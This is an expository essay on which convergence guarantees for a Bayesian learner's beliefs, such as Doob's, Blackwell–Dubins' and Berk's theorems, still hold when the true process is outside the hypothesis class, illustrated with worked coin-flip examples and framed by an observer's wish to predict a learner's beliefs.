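# Which convergence guarantees about a learning agent's beliefs survive misspecification

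## What can be promised about a learner's beliefs

A Bayesian learner has a list of hypotheses about how its data are generated, assigns a probability to each, and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as data come in. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proved many theorems about where the probabilities end up after a long run of data. Most of the famous ones assume that some hypothesis on the list is exactly true. A learner is misspecified when the process generating its data is not on the list. Nearly everything that learns about the real world is misspecified, but some of the theorems still hold in that case.

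They matter because of an outsider's question: can anyone know where a learner's beliefs will end up without knowing each step on the way?

Something like this is possible in chess. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, takes the case of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as Deep Blue, simply by making the moves they predicted. Its programmers could not play that well, so they cannot have known the moves in advance. They did know that the program would steer towards a win. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* has it, the more powerful a chess program is, the surer an onlooker can be of the result and the less sure of the next move. (The name honours the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose attempt at a story about a superhuman mind came back from the editor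 with the remark that nobody could write it.)

Confidence about the result comes from knowing how Deep Blue chooses its moves, not from forecasting them. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves at every turn, and a second program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those same probabilities. The observer's move-by-move forecasts for the two programs are identical, yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move is probably good if Deep Blue made it and probably a blunder if RandomBlue did.

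A theorem about long-run beliefs is knowledge of this kind. The observer knows the learner's update rule and something about where the data come from, but not the data themselves. Confidence that the learner will reach the truth rests on how its hypotheses relate to the world, which is much harder to check than the fact about Deep Blue that justifies confidence in it.

### One small update

A learner watching a coin might consider only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 75% of the time and that it lands heads 25% of the time. These two make up its hypothesis class, the set of descriptions to which it can give any credence. Before the first flip, the learner gives each a probability of one half (its prior).

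Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, and rescales the results to add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior. After a head, the products are ½ × ¾ = ⅜ and ½ × ¼ = ⅛, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. A second head raises the probability of the first hypothesis, which gives heads probability ¾, to 0.9, and a tail after that brings it back to 0.75. Each head triples the odds on this hypothesis and each tail divides them by three, so the posterior depends only on how many more heads than tails have come up. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, works through the general version. If one of the two hypotheses is true, the law of large numbers makes this difference grow without limit in the direction that favors it, and the probability the learner gives it approaches one.

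Now suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Neither hypothesis is right, and the learner considers no others. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds in favour of the 75% hypothesis are $3^{20}$ to one, or about 3.5 billion to one, so the learner is almost certain of a false hypothesis.

To say how false, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average log-likelihood advantage of the true process over a hypothesis, on data from the true process:

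$$KL(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta)=E_Q\left[\log\frac{q(Y)}{q_\theta(Y)}\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the true law of an observation $Y$, $Q_\theta$ is its law under hypothesis $\theta$, and the small letters are the corresponding probabilities or densities. The divergence is zero only if the two laws agree. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) point out in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping the truth and the hypothesis generally changes its value. For the 60% coin, the divergence is $0.6\log(0.6/\theta)+0.4\log(0.4/(1-\theta))$, which is about 0.054 for the 75% hypothesis and 0.274 for the 25% one. The difference, 0.22, is exactly the amount by which an average flip raises the log odds in favor of the 75% hypothesis, so the KL divergence determines the direction and speed in which this learner's beliefs move.

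A setting is realizable if the true process is in the hypothesis class. If there are countably many hypotheses and the true one has positive prior probability, however small, the prior has a "grain of truth". With a finite list of hypotheses, the two conditions are nearly equivalent. With a continuum, the true hypothesis can be in the class but have prior probability zero, and some of the theorems depend on which condition holds.

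### Six things an observer might promise

An observer could hope to promise any of the following.

- The posterior settles: for every set of hypotheses, the probability that the learner gives it approaches some limit.
- It settles on the truth: the probability of every neighbourhood of the true hypothesis goes to one. Statisticians call this consistency.
- Predictions merge with the truth: take the gap between the learner's probability and the true probability, for whichever event in the whole future makes it largest, and that gap goes to zero.
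- The posterior concentrates on the best fit: the probability outside every neighbourhood of the best-fit set (the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth) goes to zero.
- Regret stays low: the learner's total prediction loss stays near that of the best single hypothesis in its class.
- Forecasts are calibrated: of the occasions on which the learner announces a 70% chance, about 70% turn out that way.

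Concentration and low regret do not require the truth to be among the learner's hypotheses. Esponda and Pouzo prove concentration for independent draws from one fixed law, under conditions on the class and the prior, and their proof works directly under the true law. The regret bound requires even weaker assumptions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains that a Bayesian assigns any sequence of data at least the prior weight of a hypothesis times the probability that hypothesis assigns to the sequence. The coin learner's total logarithmic loss can therefore never exceed that of the 75% hypothesis by more than $\log 2$, about 0.69, whatever the coin does. The same survey lists calibration among the things that can fail without realizability, along with estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure.

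The first three promises are the classical ones. All three go wrong in the same place.

### Settling, and by whose probabilities

The promise that beliefs settle comes from Joseph Doob's martingale convergence theorem. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, and a learner's posterior is one. Suppose the coin learner assigns probability 0.9 to the 75% hypothesis. It then expects a head with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. A head would raise its posterior to 27/28, or about 0.964, and a tail would lower it to 0.75. The average of these, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, is again 0.9. It must be, because a learner that expected to become more confident should be more confident already. By Doob's theorem, a martingale confined to the range from 0 to 1 converges almost surely. The argument does not seem to require any of the hypotheses to be true.

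The 0.7 is the learner's own probability of heads, but the coin's true probability is 0.6. Under the coin's true probabilities, the expected next value of the posterior is 0.879, which is lower than its present value. If the posterior had been 0.5, the expected next value would have been 0.55, which is higher. The posterior is therefore neither a martingale nor a supermartingale (a process whose expected next value is never higher than its present one) under the coin's actual law, so the theorem does not apply to it.

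Two probability laws are involved, the true law of the data and the learner's mixture, which averages the laws of all the hypotheses using the prior probabilities as weights. Esponda and Pouzo make the general point that the martingale argument gives convergence with probability one under the mixture, while the data follow the true law. "Almost surely" in Doob's theorem means with probability one according to the learner. *Pride and Probability*, a paper from the philosophical debate on these theorems, accurately says that Bayesian agents "expect" their credences to line up with the truth.

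The learner's law and the true law can be as far apart as any two probability laws. The coin learner gives probability one to the event that the long-run share of heads is either 25% or 75%, and no finite run of flips can change that. Under the 60% coin, this event has probability zero. The actual sequence of flips therefore falls, with probability one, in the set of sequences to which the learner gives probability zero, and a theorem that makes an exception for that set doesn't apply to the actual sequence.

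The posterior still converges in this example, but it does so because the law of large numbers keeps heads steadily in the lead. If the coin were fair instead of landing heads 60% of the time, the two hypotheses would fit equally well. Esponda and Pouzo show that the posterior would then swing forever between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other, while the learner remained sure that its beliefs would converge.

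A grain of truth closes the gap. If the mixture gives weight $w > 0$ to the true process, then it gives every event at least $w$ times the event's true probability. Any event that the learner thinks has probability zero therefore has true probability zero. This argument works for any positive $w$, even one in a billion, but fails when $w = 0$.

### Settling on the truth

In 1949 Doob proved a stronger result, that the posterior concentrates around the true hypothesis whenever that hypothesis belongs to a certain set with prior probability one. The theorem assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed law and that the hypotheses are identifiable, which means that different hypotheses imply different laws for the data. It also assumes a technical measurability condition, which takes up most of the full proof in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018).

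The proof has two steps. First, the learner's expectation of any well-behaved quantity is a martingale, so it converges to what the learner would expect after seeing the entire infinite sequence of data. Second, the entire sequence identifies the true hypothesis, because observed frequencies tend to the true probabilities and only one hypothesis has those probabilities. Misspecification breaks both steps. The expectation is a martingale under the wrong probability law, and the observed frequencies of a coin with a 60% chance of heads match neither hypothesis if the learner considers only 25% and 75%.

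Even when the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers, the clause "with prior probability one" in Doob's theorem deserves suspicion. Liang gives the example of a learner whose prior puts all its probability on the value zero. The learner will never learn any other value, yet the theorem holds trivially because the other values together have prior probability zero. Miller replies that the problem is the bad prior. With finitely many parameters and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume and are hardly worth worrying about. Miller grants, however, that the theorem cannot guarantee convergence at any particular value. This is a serious limitation for an outside observer, who cares about the one process that is actually running. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) makes the same distinction, saying that Doob's result may be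 all a Bayesian needs, but that a frequentist needs convergence under the true law, which is strictly more. Lorraine Schwartz gave conditions for that in 1965, also assuming that the model is correct.

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), the philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) bases an objection to Bayesianism on this gap, starting from results of David Freedman. For a chance process with finitely many outcomes, such as a die, any prior that gives some probability to every region of the hypothesis space is consistent everywhere. For a process with infinitely many outcomes, a typical prior of that kind is consistent only on a "meagre" set of hypotheses, meaning one that is negligibly small in a standard topological sense. One can build a prior that does not exclude the true hypothesis but still leads the learner, on ordinary data, to a false hypothesis chosen in advance.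 In each of these cases, the learner assigns probability zero to its own failure.

Belot's own example is a learner that watches a sequence of zeros and ones and has to judge whether it is periodic. The learner is open-minded if, whatever it has seen, some continuation would bring its credence in "periodic" to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. If the learner is open-minded, an adversary can alternate the two kinds of continuation forever, so that the learner keeps changing its mind. Belot proves that the sequences without this effect form a meagre set. In that sense the sequences with it are typical, yet the learner is certain that it will not see one.

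The size of the threat is open to dispute. As Belot notes, a set can be large in his topological sense and still have length zero, so the result does not show how often a learner would fail to converge to the truth. *Bayesian Humility* (2022) allows Bayesians to doubt their own convergence if they give up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a sequence of mutually exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them occurs. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that most of the worry disappears if convergence is read as a claim about a large but finite number of observations. Both replies defend the learner's rationality, but neither gives an observer a reason to treat the learner's certainty that it will succeed as evidence that it will. This problem arises even without misspecification, since the truth is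 in the hypothesis class in Belot's cases.

### Merging with the truth

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the third classical result in 1962. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* states it for two probability laws, which can be those of two learners or of a learner and the world. In the second case, the learner must assign positive probability to every event that has positive true probability, a condition called absolute continuity. The largest gap between the learner's probabilities and the true ones, over all events in the whole future, then goes to zero on almost every path that the true law generates.

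The proof tracks the ratio $Z_n$ of the probability that the true law gives to the first $n$ observations to the probability that the learner gave them. Under the learner's law this ratio is a martingale, and given absolute continuity it converges to a limit $Z$. The largest gap at time $n$ turns out to be

$$d_n=\frac{E\left[\,|Z-Z_n|\;\middle|\;\text{data so far}\right]}{2Z_n}$$

where the expectation is the learner's. The numerator goes to zero, the denominator goes to a positive number on almost every true path, and so the gap closes.

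With the 60% coin and the two-hypothesis learner, $Z_n$ has no finite limit. It grows by about 5.6% per flip on average, a rate given by the KL divergence of 0.054. The event that the long-run share of heads is 60% has true probability one, but the learner gives it probability zero however many flips it sees, so the gap stays at one, its maximum. *Understanding the merging of opinions* describes the same outcome for two people, one sure that a coin lands heads two times in three and the other sure that it is fair.

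Failing to merge is less serious than it sounds. The misspecified learner's forecast for the next flip ends up near 75% when the truth is 60%, and whether that 15-point error matters depends on the purpose. Merging is also so demanding that some good learners fail to achieve it. A learner with a smooth prior over every bias between 0 and 1 has the truth in its class, so the setting is realizable. Its posterior is consistent, and its next-flip forecasts converge to the true bias. But QuantEcon shows that its forecasts of the whole future never merge with the truth. A smooth prior gives probability zero to any exact bias, and hence to the exact long-run frequency, so it has no grain of truth.

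Two such learners do merge with each other. In QuantEcon's simulation, a sceptic who starts with an 11% forecast of heads and an optimist who starts with 89% both watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The gap between their forecasts of the whole future falls from 0.99 to 0.23 in 600 flips. Learners can therefore come to agree about the whole future while each stays at the maximum distance from the truth, so their agreement doesn't prove that the theorem's condition holds between them and the world.

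Where merging holds, it covers only beliefs about what happens under the policy the learner actually follows. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes that beliefs about what would have happened under a different policy can stay wrong.

### Why the truth is seldom on the list

A grain of truth would solve many of these problems, but adding hypotheses to a prior cannot ensure one for every possible truth. At most $n$ hypotheses can each have a probability above $1/n$, so a prior can give positive probability to only countably many hypotheses. The possible infinite sequences of coin flips are uncountable, so any prior gives probability zero to almost all of them, and no prior satisfies the condition of Blackwell and Dubins against every possible truth. A smooth prior over a family of processes partly avoids this limit, but only for processes inside the family.

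Size is a further obstacle for a learner that is part of the world. An exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the learner, which would be as big as the learner itself. As *Embedded Agency* puts it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head". *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* makes a similar point about computation, that a learner cannot specify a hypothesis with greater computational complexity than its own. The essay introduces Vanessa Kosoy's research programme and quotes her conclusion that Bayesian agents hold, with probability one, "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

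Sometimes realizability is impossible. *Embedded Agency* describes a mapmaker who must draw the final route of a road still under construction, while the builders look at the map and make the road differ from it. No map can be correct, however many the mapmaker considers. Players in a game who try to predict and outwit one another are in a similar position.

A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* challenged the argument from complexity with a counterexample. A learner has to find out which of two functions is labelling graphs. One function gives the size of the largest group of points that all connect to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group in which no two connect. Both are infeasible to compute on large graphs in general. But the learner can ask for the label of a large graph in which every point connects to every other. The first function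 returns the number of points and the second returns one, so a single query identifies the function. The learner can therefore identify a process that it could not feasibly simulate. Someone replying beneath the essay accepted the example but called such cases contrived, because nobody is likely to find a hypothesis class that people can write down, that a machine can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right for a learner operating in the wider world, but a learner with a narrow task, such as estimating the failure rate of one well-understood component, may still have the truth in its hypothesis class.

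## A coin whose true bias is not on the list

The easiest misspecified learner to analyse watches independent draws from a fixed source and cannot influence them. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, the source is a fair coin, but the learner considers only four biases (probabilities of heads): 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The true bias, 0.5, is not on the list.

Suppose the learner starts with equal probabilities on the four candidate biases, and the first 100 flips give 50 heads and 50 tails. Under a candidate bias $\theta$, this sequence has probability $\theta^{50}(1-\theta)^{50}$, so the learner's odds between any two candidates after these flips are the ratio of their values of this expression.

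| Candidate | KL divergence from the fair coin | Odds for 0.6 over this candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.020 | |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | about 800 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.144 | about 230,000 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | about $2\times10^{21}$ to 1 |

The learner is now 99.87% sure that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The divergence for the 0.3 hypothesis is larger than for the 0.6 hypothesis by 0.0668 nats (natural-log units) per flip, or 6.68 nats over 100 flips, so the odds in favor of 0.6 are $e^{6.68}$, or about 800, to 1.

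The odds in actual runs vary widely around that figure. Replacing one head with a tail divides the odds by 3.5, so 45 heads give odds of only 1.5 to 1, and with 44 the learner leans towards 0.3. A fair coin gives 44 heads or fewer in about 14% of runs of this length, but after 1,000 flips the learner leans towards 0.3 in fewer than one run in 2,000.

### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that something similar happens to Bayesians with wrong models in general. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside the best-fit set, which Berk called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, the support of the prior and the actual distribution of the data.

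Esponda and Pouzo give a quantitative version. Besides independent draws from one law, it has four conditions:

- The hypothesis class is compact. For a class described by a few numbers, this means that the set of allowed values is bounded and includes its own edges.
- A small change in the hypothesis makes only a small change in the probability of each observation.
- For each observation, the likelihood ratio between the truth and a hypothesis stays within limits that are the same for all hypotheses, and these limits are finite on average.
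- The prior density stays above some positive floor over the whole class.

Let $C$ be any closed set of hypotheses that contains no best fit, and let $\rho$ be the smallest KL divergence in $C$ minus the smallest in the whole class. With probability one under the true law, the posterior probability of $C$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-\rho t}$, up to factors that grow more slowly than any exponential.

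The proof starts by rewriting Bayes' rule. After $t$ observations,

$$\mu_t(C)=\frac{I_t(C)}{I_t(\Theta)},\qquad I_t(A)=\int_A \exp\bigl(-t\,L_t(\theta)\bigr)\,d\mu_0(\theta),$$

$$L_t(\theta)=\frac1t\sum_{i\le t}\bigl[\log q(Y_i)-\log q_\theta(Y_i)\bigr].$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior, $\Theta$ is the class, and $L_t(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood of the data so far under the truth minus that under $\theta$. The learner doesn't know $q$, but $q$ appears in both integrals and cancels.

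For any single hypothesis $\theta$, $L_t(\theta)$ is an average of independent terms whose mean is the KL divergence, so it converges to the KL divergence by the law of large numbers. But the integrals run over infinitely many hypotheses, and at every time $t$, $L_t(\theta)$ could still be far from its limit for some of them. The first three conditions rule this out by ensuring that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a time after which $L_t(\theta)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the KL divergence for all hypotheses at once.

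Write $K^*$ for the smallest divergence in the class. From that time on, the numerator is at most $e^{-t(K^*+\rho-\varepsilon)}$, since every hypothesis in $C$ has a divergence of at least $K^*+\rho$. The denominator is at least as large as the contribution from hypotheses with divergence below $K^*+\varepsilon$. The prior gives these some positive probability $m_\varepsilon$, so they contribute at least $m_\varepsilon e^{-t(K^*+2\varepsilon)}$. Dividing,

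$$\mu_t(C)\le\frac{1}{m_\varepsilon}\,e^{-t(\rho-3\varepsilon)}.$$

Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the rate is $\rho$. (Esponda and Pouzo's sketch fixes the neighbourhood's size at half the gap, so it gives only half this rate. Shrinking the neighbourhood recovers the full rate.) The result does not depend on the size of the smallest divergence, $K^*$.

With a finite list of coins, compactness and continuity hold automatically. The learner only needs to give the best fit a positive prior probability and to consider no hypothesis that rules out something the coin can do. The bound on likelihood ratios ensures the second requirement. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) point out in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that the bound implies every observation could have come from the learner's model. The second requirement matters because, if a learner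 considers only a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails, both hypotheses have probability zero after one head and one tail, and Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero.

The class does not have to be compact. *Convergence rate of Markov chain methods for genomic motif discovery* (Woodard and Rosenthal, 2013) restates Berk's assumptions in a slightly more general form, which allows an unbounded class if the fit becomes arbitrarily bad far out. A learner estimating the mean of a bell curve, where the mean could be any number, would normally meet this condition. In very rich classes, the difficulty is the numerator of the posterior probability. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which prior probability near the best fit is not enough for the posterior to concentrate there, and *Misspecification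 in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) adds a condition on the size of the class.

Chance comes into the proof only through the law of large numbers. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2023), in *Pathwise concentration bounds for Bayesian beliefs*, separate it out. They prove that the posterior concentrates on the distributions that come close to minimising the KL divergence from the observed frequencies, uniformly over all possible data, and they use this to give a rate for Berk's result. For the coin the relation is exact. If a share $f$ of $t$ flips has come up heads and the priors are equal, the odds for $\theta_1$ over $\theta_2$ are

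$$\exp\bigl(t\,[KL(f\,\|\,\theta_2)-KL(f\,\|\,\theta_1)]\bigr).$$

An observer who sees the share of heads therefore knows the learner's beliefs without assuming anything about the coin. The observer has to assume that the flips are independent only when forecasting the share.

### Two candidates that fit equally well

Suppose the same learner, which considers only 0.25 and 0.75, watches a fair coin. Both hypotheses have a divergence of 0.144 from the fair coin, so the best-fit set is the whole list and Berk's theorem excludes neither hypothesis.

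Each head triples the odds for 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so under a fair coin the log odds follow a random walk without drift. Such a walk passes every level infinitely often, so the learner keeps switching from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other. A different prior changes where the walk starts but doesn't stop the swings. Berk used a coin-tossing example of this kind to show that the posterior need not converge, in any sense, to a limiting distribution over the best-fit set.

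A learner with balanced evidence seldom stays undecided. It is at least 99% sure of one candidate in 62% of runs after 100 flips, and in 96% of runs after 10,000. The blog post *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) calls this "Berk's paradox". Across many data sets, the two hypotheses would win equally often, as they should, but the posterior from any single data set hardly reflects that symmetry. As a result, the learner's forecasts get worse. Before the first flip it gives heads a probability of 50%, which is correct, but after 10,000 flips its forecast is nearly always within one percentage point of 25% or 75%.

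An observer can predict that the learner will usually be confident that the coin is unfair, but on a given distant date it is about equally likely to favour either direction of bias. If every hypothesis in the set would lead to acceptable behaviour, it doesn't matter which one the learner currently believes. But if one of them would lead to harm, the theorem doesn't protect against it, because the learner will come to believe that one too.

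The agent never stops switching between the two hypotheses, but the switches become rarer. In a long run of flips, whatever its length, there is about an even chance that the two hypotheses are never tied in the second half, and about a one-in-five chance that they are never tied in the last 90%. An observer who sees the agent favor the same hypothesis through millions of flips could easily conclude, wrongly, that its beliefs have converged.

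Exact ties are rare, but near-ties behave like ties for a long time. If the coin's true bias is 0.501, then 0.75 is the unique best fit and the learner eventually settles on it. But after 250,000 flips, about one learner in six still favours 0.25.

Two coins can tie for best fit only if the list has a gap between them. A learner that considers every bias in some interval has one best fit, because the divergence has a single lowest point there. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point without assuming a correct model, and finds that exponential models, which include coin flips and bell curves, meet them under mild assumptions.

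Ties of another sort arise when different parameter values imply the same distribution of data. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that with a continuum of hypotheses an observer can sometimes predict which of them the learner will come to believe. Jin's running example is a worker with a stalled career who explains it by two numbers between 0 and 1, ability $q$ and circumstances $c$. The divergence is

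$$K(q,c)=\tfrac12\,q^2\left[(c-d)^2+(q-c)^2\right]$$

for some fixed $d$ between 0 and 1. It is zero along the whole line $q=0$, where the worker has no ability and circumstances can be anything. It is also zero at the single point $q=c=d$, where the worker has ability but circumstances exactly cancel it. Both explanations fit perfectly.

After $t$ observations, the posterior spreads over the hypotheses whose divergence is below about $1/t$. Near the line, these fill a strip about $t^{-1/2}$ wide. Near the point, they fill a disc of radius about $t^{-1/2}$, whose area is of order $t^{-1}$. The odds in favour of the line therefore grow like $\sqrt t$ for any smooth, positive prior, and the worker ends up blaming a lack of ability. In general, if the volume of nearly fitting hypotheses around a best fit shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the posterior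 concentrates on the best fits with the smallest $\lambda$. Jin calls $\lambda$ the local learning coefficient.

The main theorem assumes that tied hypotheses make the same predictions. Biases of 0.25 and 0.75 make different predictions, so the theorem does not break the tie between them. Volume shifts the log odds only by order $\log t$, while random variation in the data shifts the log odds between hypotheses with different predictions by order $\sqrt t$, which is much larger when $t$ is large.

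### Maximum likelihood

None of this depends much on being Bayesian. The method of maximum likelihood uses no prior and picks the hypothesis under which the observed data are most probable. The econometrician Halbert White showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) that when the model is wrong, the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. White credits Berk and the statistician Peter Huber with independently being the first to study the question, Berk from a Bayesian approach and Huber from a classical one.

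The limits coincide because maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising $L_t(\theta)$, which converges to the KL divergence by the law of large numbers, as in Berk's proof. With the four candidates 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, maximum likelihood picks 0.6 whenever the share of heads lies between 44.7% and 77.4%. A fair coin's share of heads eventually enters that range and stays there. With the candidates 0.25 and 0.75, the estimate jumps each time the majority switches between heads and tails, so convergence to a single value requires a unique best fit here too.

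Agreement between the two methods is little evidence that they are right, because they share a hypothesis class and its error. The same is true of two Bayesians who come to agree. White also devised tests for misspecification, which are more informative than agreement, and showed that the standard likelihood-based tests are invalid when the model is wrong.

### Speed, misfit and usefulness

Berk's theorem does not give the number of flips the learner needs to settle, which depends on the prior and on the gap in KL divergence between the two best candidates. If the learner had started with odds of a million to one for 0.3 over 0.6, it would have taken about 207 flips of a fair coin, on average, to make the odds even. If the second-best candidate had been 0.39 instead of 0.3, the gap would have been only 0.0044 nats per flip, and the learner would typically have needed about 1,500 flips instead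 of 100 to reach odds of 800 to 1. An observer can calculate the gap in advance only by knowing the true bias.

A learner that has to approximate its posterior may take much longer. Woodard and Rosenthal studied a popular program that finds short recurring patterns in DNA by exploring the posterior in small random steps. More data sharpen the exact posterior, but they also make it harder to compute if the expected log-likelihood has two separate peaks. By the reasoning in Berk's proof, the posterior probability of the region between the peaks falls exponentially as the DNA sequence gets longer, so the program needs exponentially many steps to cross it.

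Fast convergence is not a sign of a good fit either. Suppose the learner considers only 0.9 and 0.99. It settles on 0.9, which is much further from the truth than 0.6 was, about 16 times as fast as the first learner came to prefer 0.6 to 0.3, because 0.99 fits so much worse than 0.9. After six flips, the odds in favor of 0.9 are typically 800 to 1. The posterior compares hypotheses only with each other, so a hypothesis can have a high posterior probability and still fit the data terribly.

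The data may show that the model is misspecified even when the posterior doesn't. Liang points out that a learner can become ever more certain of a hypothesis while the observed sequence becomes ever less likely under its model. For example, suppose the learner that settled on 0.6 has now seen 500 heads in 1,000 flips. If the bias were 0.6, the chance of so few heads would be about one in ten billion. A direct check against the data would reject 0.6, but the learner is nearly certain of it because every alternative on its list fits even worse.

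Whether the best fit is good enough also depends on its use. KL divergence heavily penalises a hypothesis for assigning very low probability to something that happens, so the best fit may not be the candidate closest to the true bias. If the true bias is 0.9 and the candidates are 0.8 and 0.99, the learner settles on 0.8, although 0.99 is closer. A modest error about single flips can also become a large error about rare combinations. A fair coin lands tails ten times in a row about once in 1,000 tries, but a coin with a bias of 0.6 does so about once in 9,500. If ten tails in a row represented a harm, a learner that settled on 0.6 for a fair coin would understate the risk about ninefold.

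Even for predicting the next flip, the learner could do better with its existing hypotheses. If it kept a probability of two thirds on 0.6 and one third on 0.3, its forecast would be exactly 0.5. A learner using Bayes' rule cannot keep those probabilities, because the data favour 0.6 over 0.3 and it becomes nearly certain of 0.6. More generally, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) argue in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that economists have been too quick to treat departures from Bayes' rule as errors, and show that some non-Bayesian ways of updating can outperform it when the model is wrong.

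## A coin-flip model facing a patterned sequence

A learner can have every possible bias on its list and still be misspecified, because it can wrongly assume that the flips are independent. The learners in the last section were right about independence but had the wrong list of biases.

Suppose a learner assumes that a coin has a fixed, unknown bias and starts with a uniform prior over biases between 0 and 1. After $r$ heads in $n$ flips, it assigns probability $(r+1)/(n+2)$ to heads on the next flip, which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin does have a fixed bias, these forecasts converge to it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies the rule to two deterministic sequences.

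In the first sequence, tails and heads strictly alternate. The share of heads and the learner's forecast both tend to one half, and the posterior concentrates around a bias of one half. That is the best approximation in the class, and it accurately predicts how many heads will come up in the next thousand flips. But it is useless for predicting the next flip, because the learner gives a probability of about 50% to an outcome that anyone could predict after watching for a minute.

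The second sequence has 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, each run twice as long as the one before. After every run of tails, exactly a third of all flips so far have been heads. After every run of heads, the share is close to two thirds (5 of 7, 21 of 31, 85 of 127). The forecast follows this share, so after 1,023 flips it is 33%, but the next 1,024 flips are all heads. The forecast climbs back to 50% after 341 of them and reaches 67% by the end of the run. The next 2,048 flips are all tails.

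The learner's belief about the bias behaves even worse than its forecast. After 1,023 flips the learner is nearly certain that the bias lies between 0.29 and 0.38, but after 2,047 flips it is nearly certain that the bias is between 0.63 and 0.70. The posterior gets narrower with every run but never stops moving, so an observer cannot use the learner's growing confidence to judge whether its belief will last.

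An endless series of doubling runs is unlikely in practice, but any learner that weighs all its past data equally has the same difficulty each time a long stable period ends. The longer the period lasted, the longer the learner takes to unlearn it.

### What concentration requires of dependent data

Berk's theorem assumes independent draws, so it does not cover either sequence. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition. For each hypothesis $\theta$, the average log-likelihood ratio between the hypothesis and the truth has to settle down, with probability one, to some limit:

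$$\frac1t\log\frac{f_\theta(X_1,\dots,X_t)}{p(X_1,\dots,X_t)}\;\longrightarrow\;-h(\theta)$$

Here $p$ and $f_\theta$ are the probabilities (or densities) of the data under the true process and under the hypothesis $\theta$. The limit $h(\theta)$ is a divergence rate, the KL divergence per observation over a long stretch of data. Given some further conditions on the prior, the posterior probability of a set of hypotheses goes to zero if the lowest divergence rate in that set is higher than the lowest in the whole class. This can hold even when the data depend on their own past in complicated ways and every hypothesis is false.

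The further conditions limit how much prior probability can go to hypotheses whose averages settle slowly. Shalizi's example of what can go wrong without them is the hypothesis that the data seen so far will repeat forever. It gives those data probability one, so it fits them better than every sensible rival, but it fails within a few observations. A very flexible class always contains a new hypothesis of this kind, and these hypotheses can dominate the posterior one after another unless their prior probabilities are tiny. Whether a prior satisfies the conditions also depends on the true process, so an observer who knows only the prior can't check them.

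For the patterned coin the first condition is easy to examine. The true process gives the actual sequence probability one, so the average for a fixed bias $\theta$ is

$$f_t\log\theta+(1-f_t)\log(1-\theta),$$

where $f_t$ is the share of heads so far. Under strict alternation $f_t$ tends to one half, every average settles, and the divergence rate is lowest at $\theta=\tfrac12$. Under the doubling runs $f_t$ never settles, and neither does the average for any bias except one half. For a bias of 0.6 it moves back and forth between about −0.78 and −0.65, and for a bias of 0.4 it does the same in the opposite phase. Neither hypothesis has a divergence rate. There is a best fit so far at any given time, but no best fit that the learner could end up with.

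This failure differs from the one in the last section, where a learner watching a fair coin switched forever between biases of 0.25 and 0.75. There, each hypothesis had a divergence rate, and the favored hypothesis changed only because of random fluctuations in the log odds, which grow like the square root of the number of flips. Under the doubling runs, the swings in the log odds grow in proportion to the number of flips. The log odds for 0.6 over 0.4 are −138 after 1,023 flips and +277 after 2,047.

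Shalizi thinks the condition might be weakened further, but finds it hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed if a hypothesis's past likelihood were no guide to its future likelihood. The doubling runs support this doubt for the fixed-bias learner.

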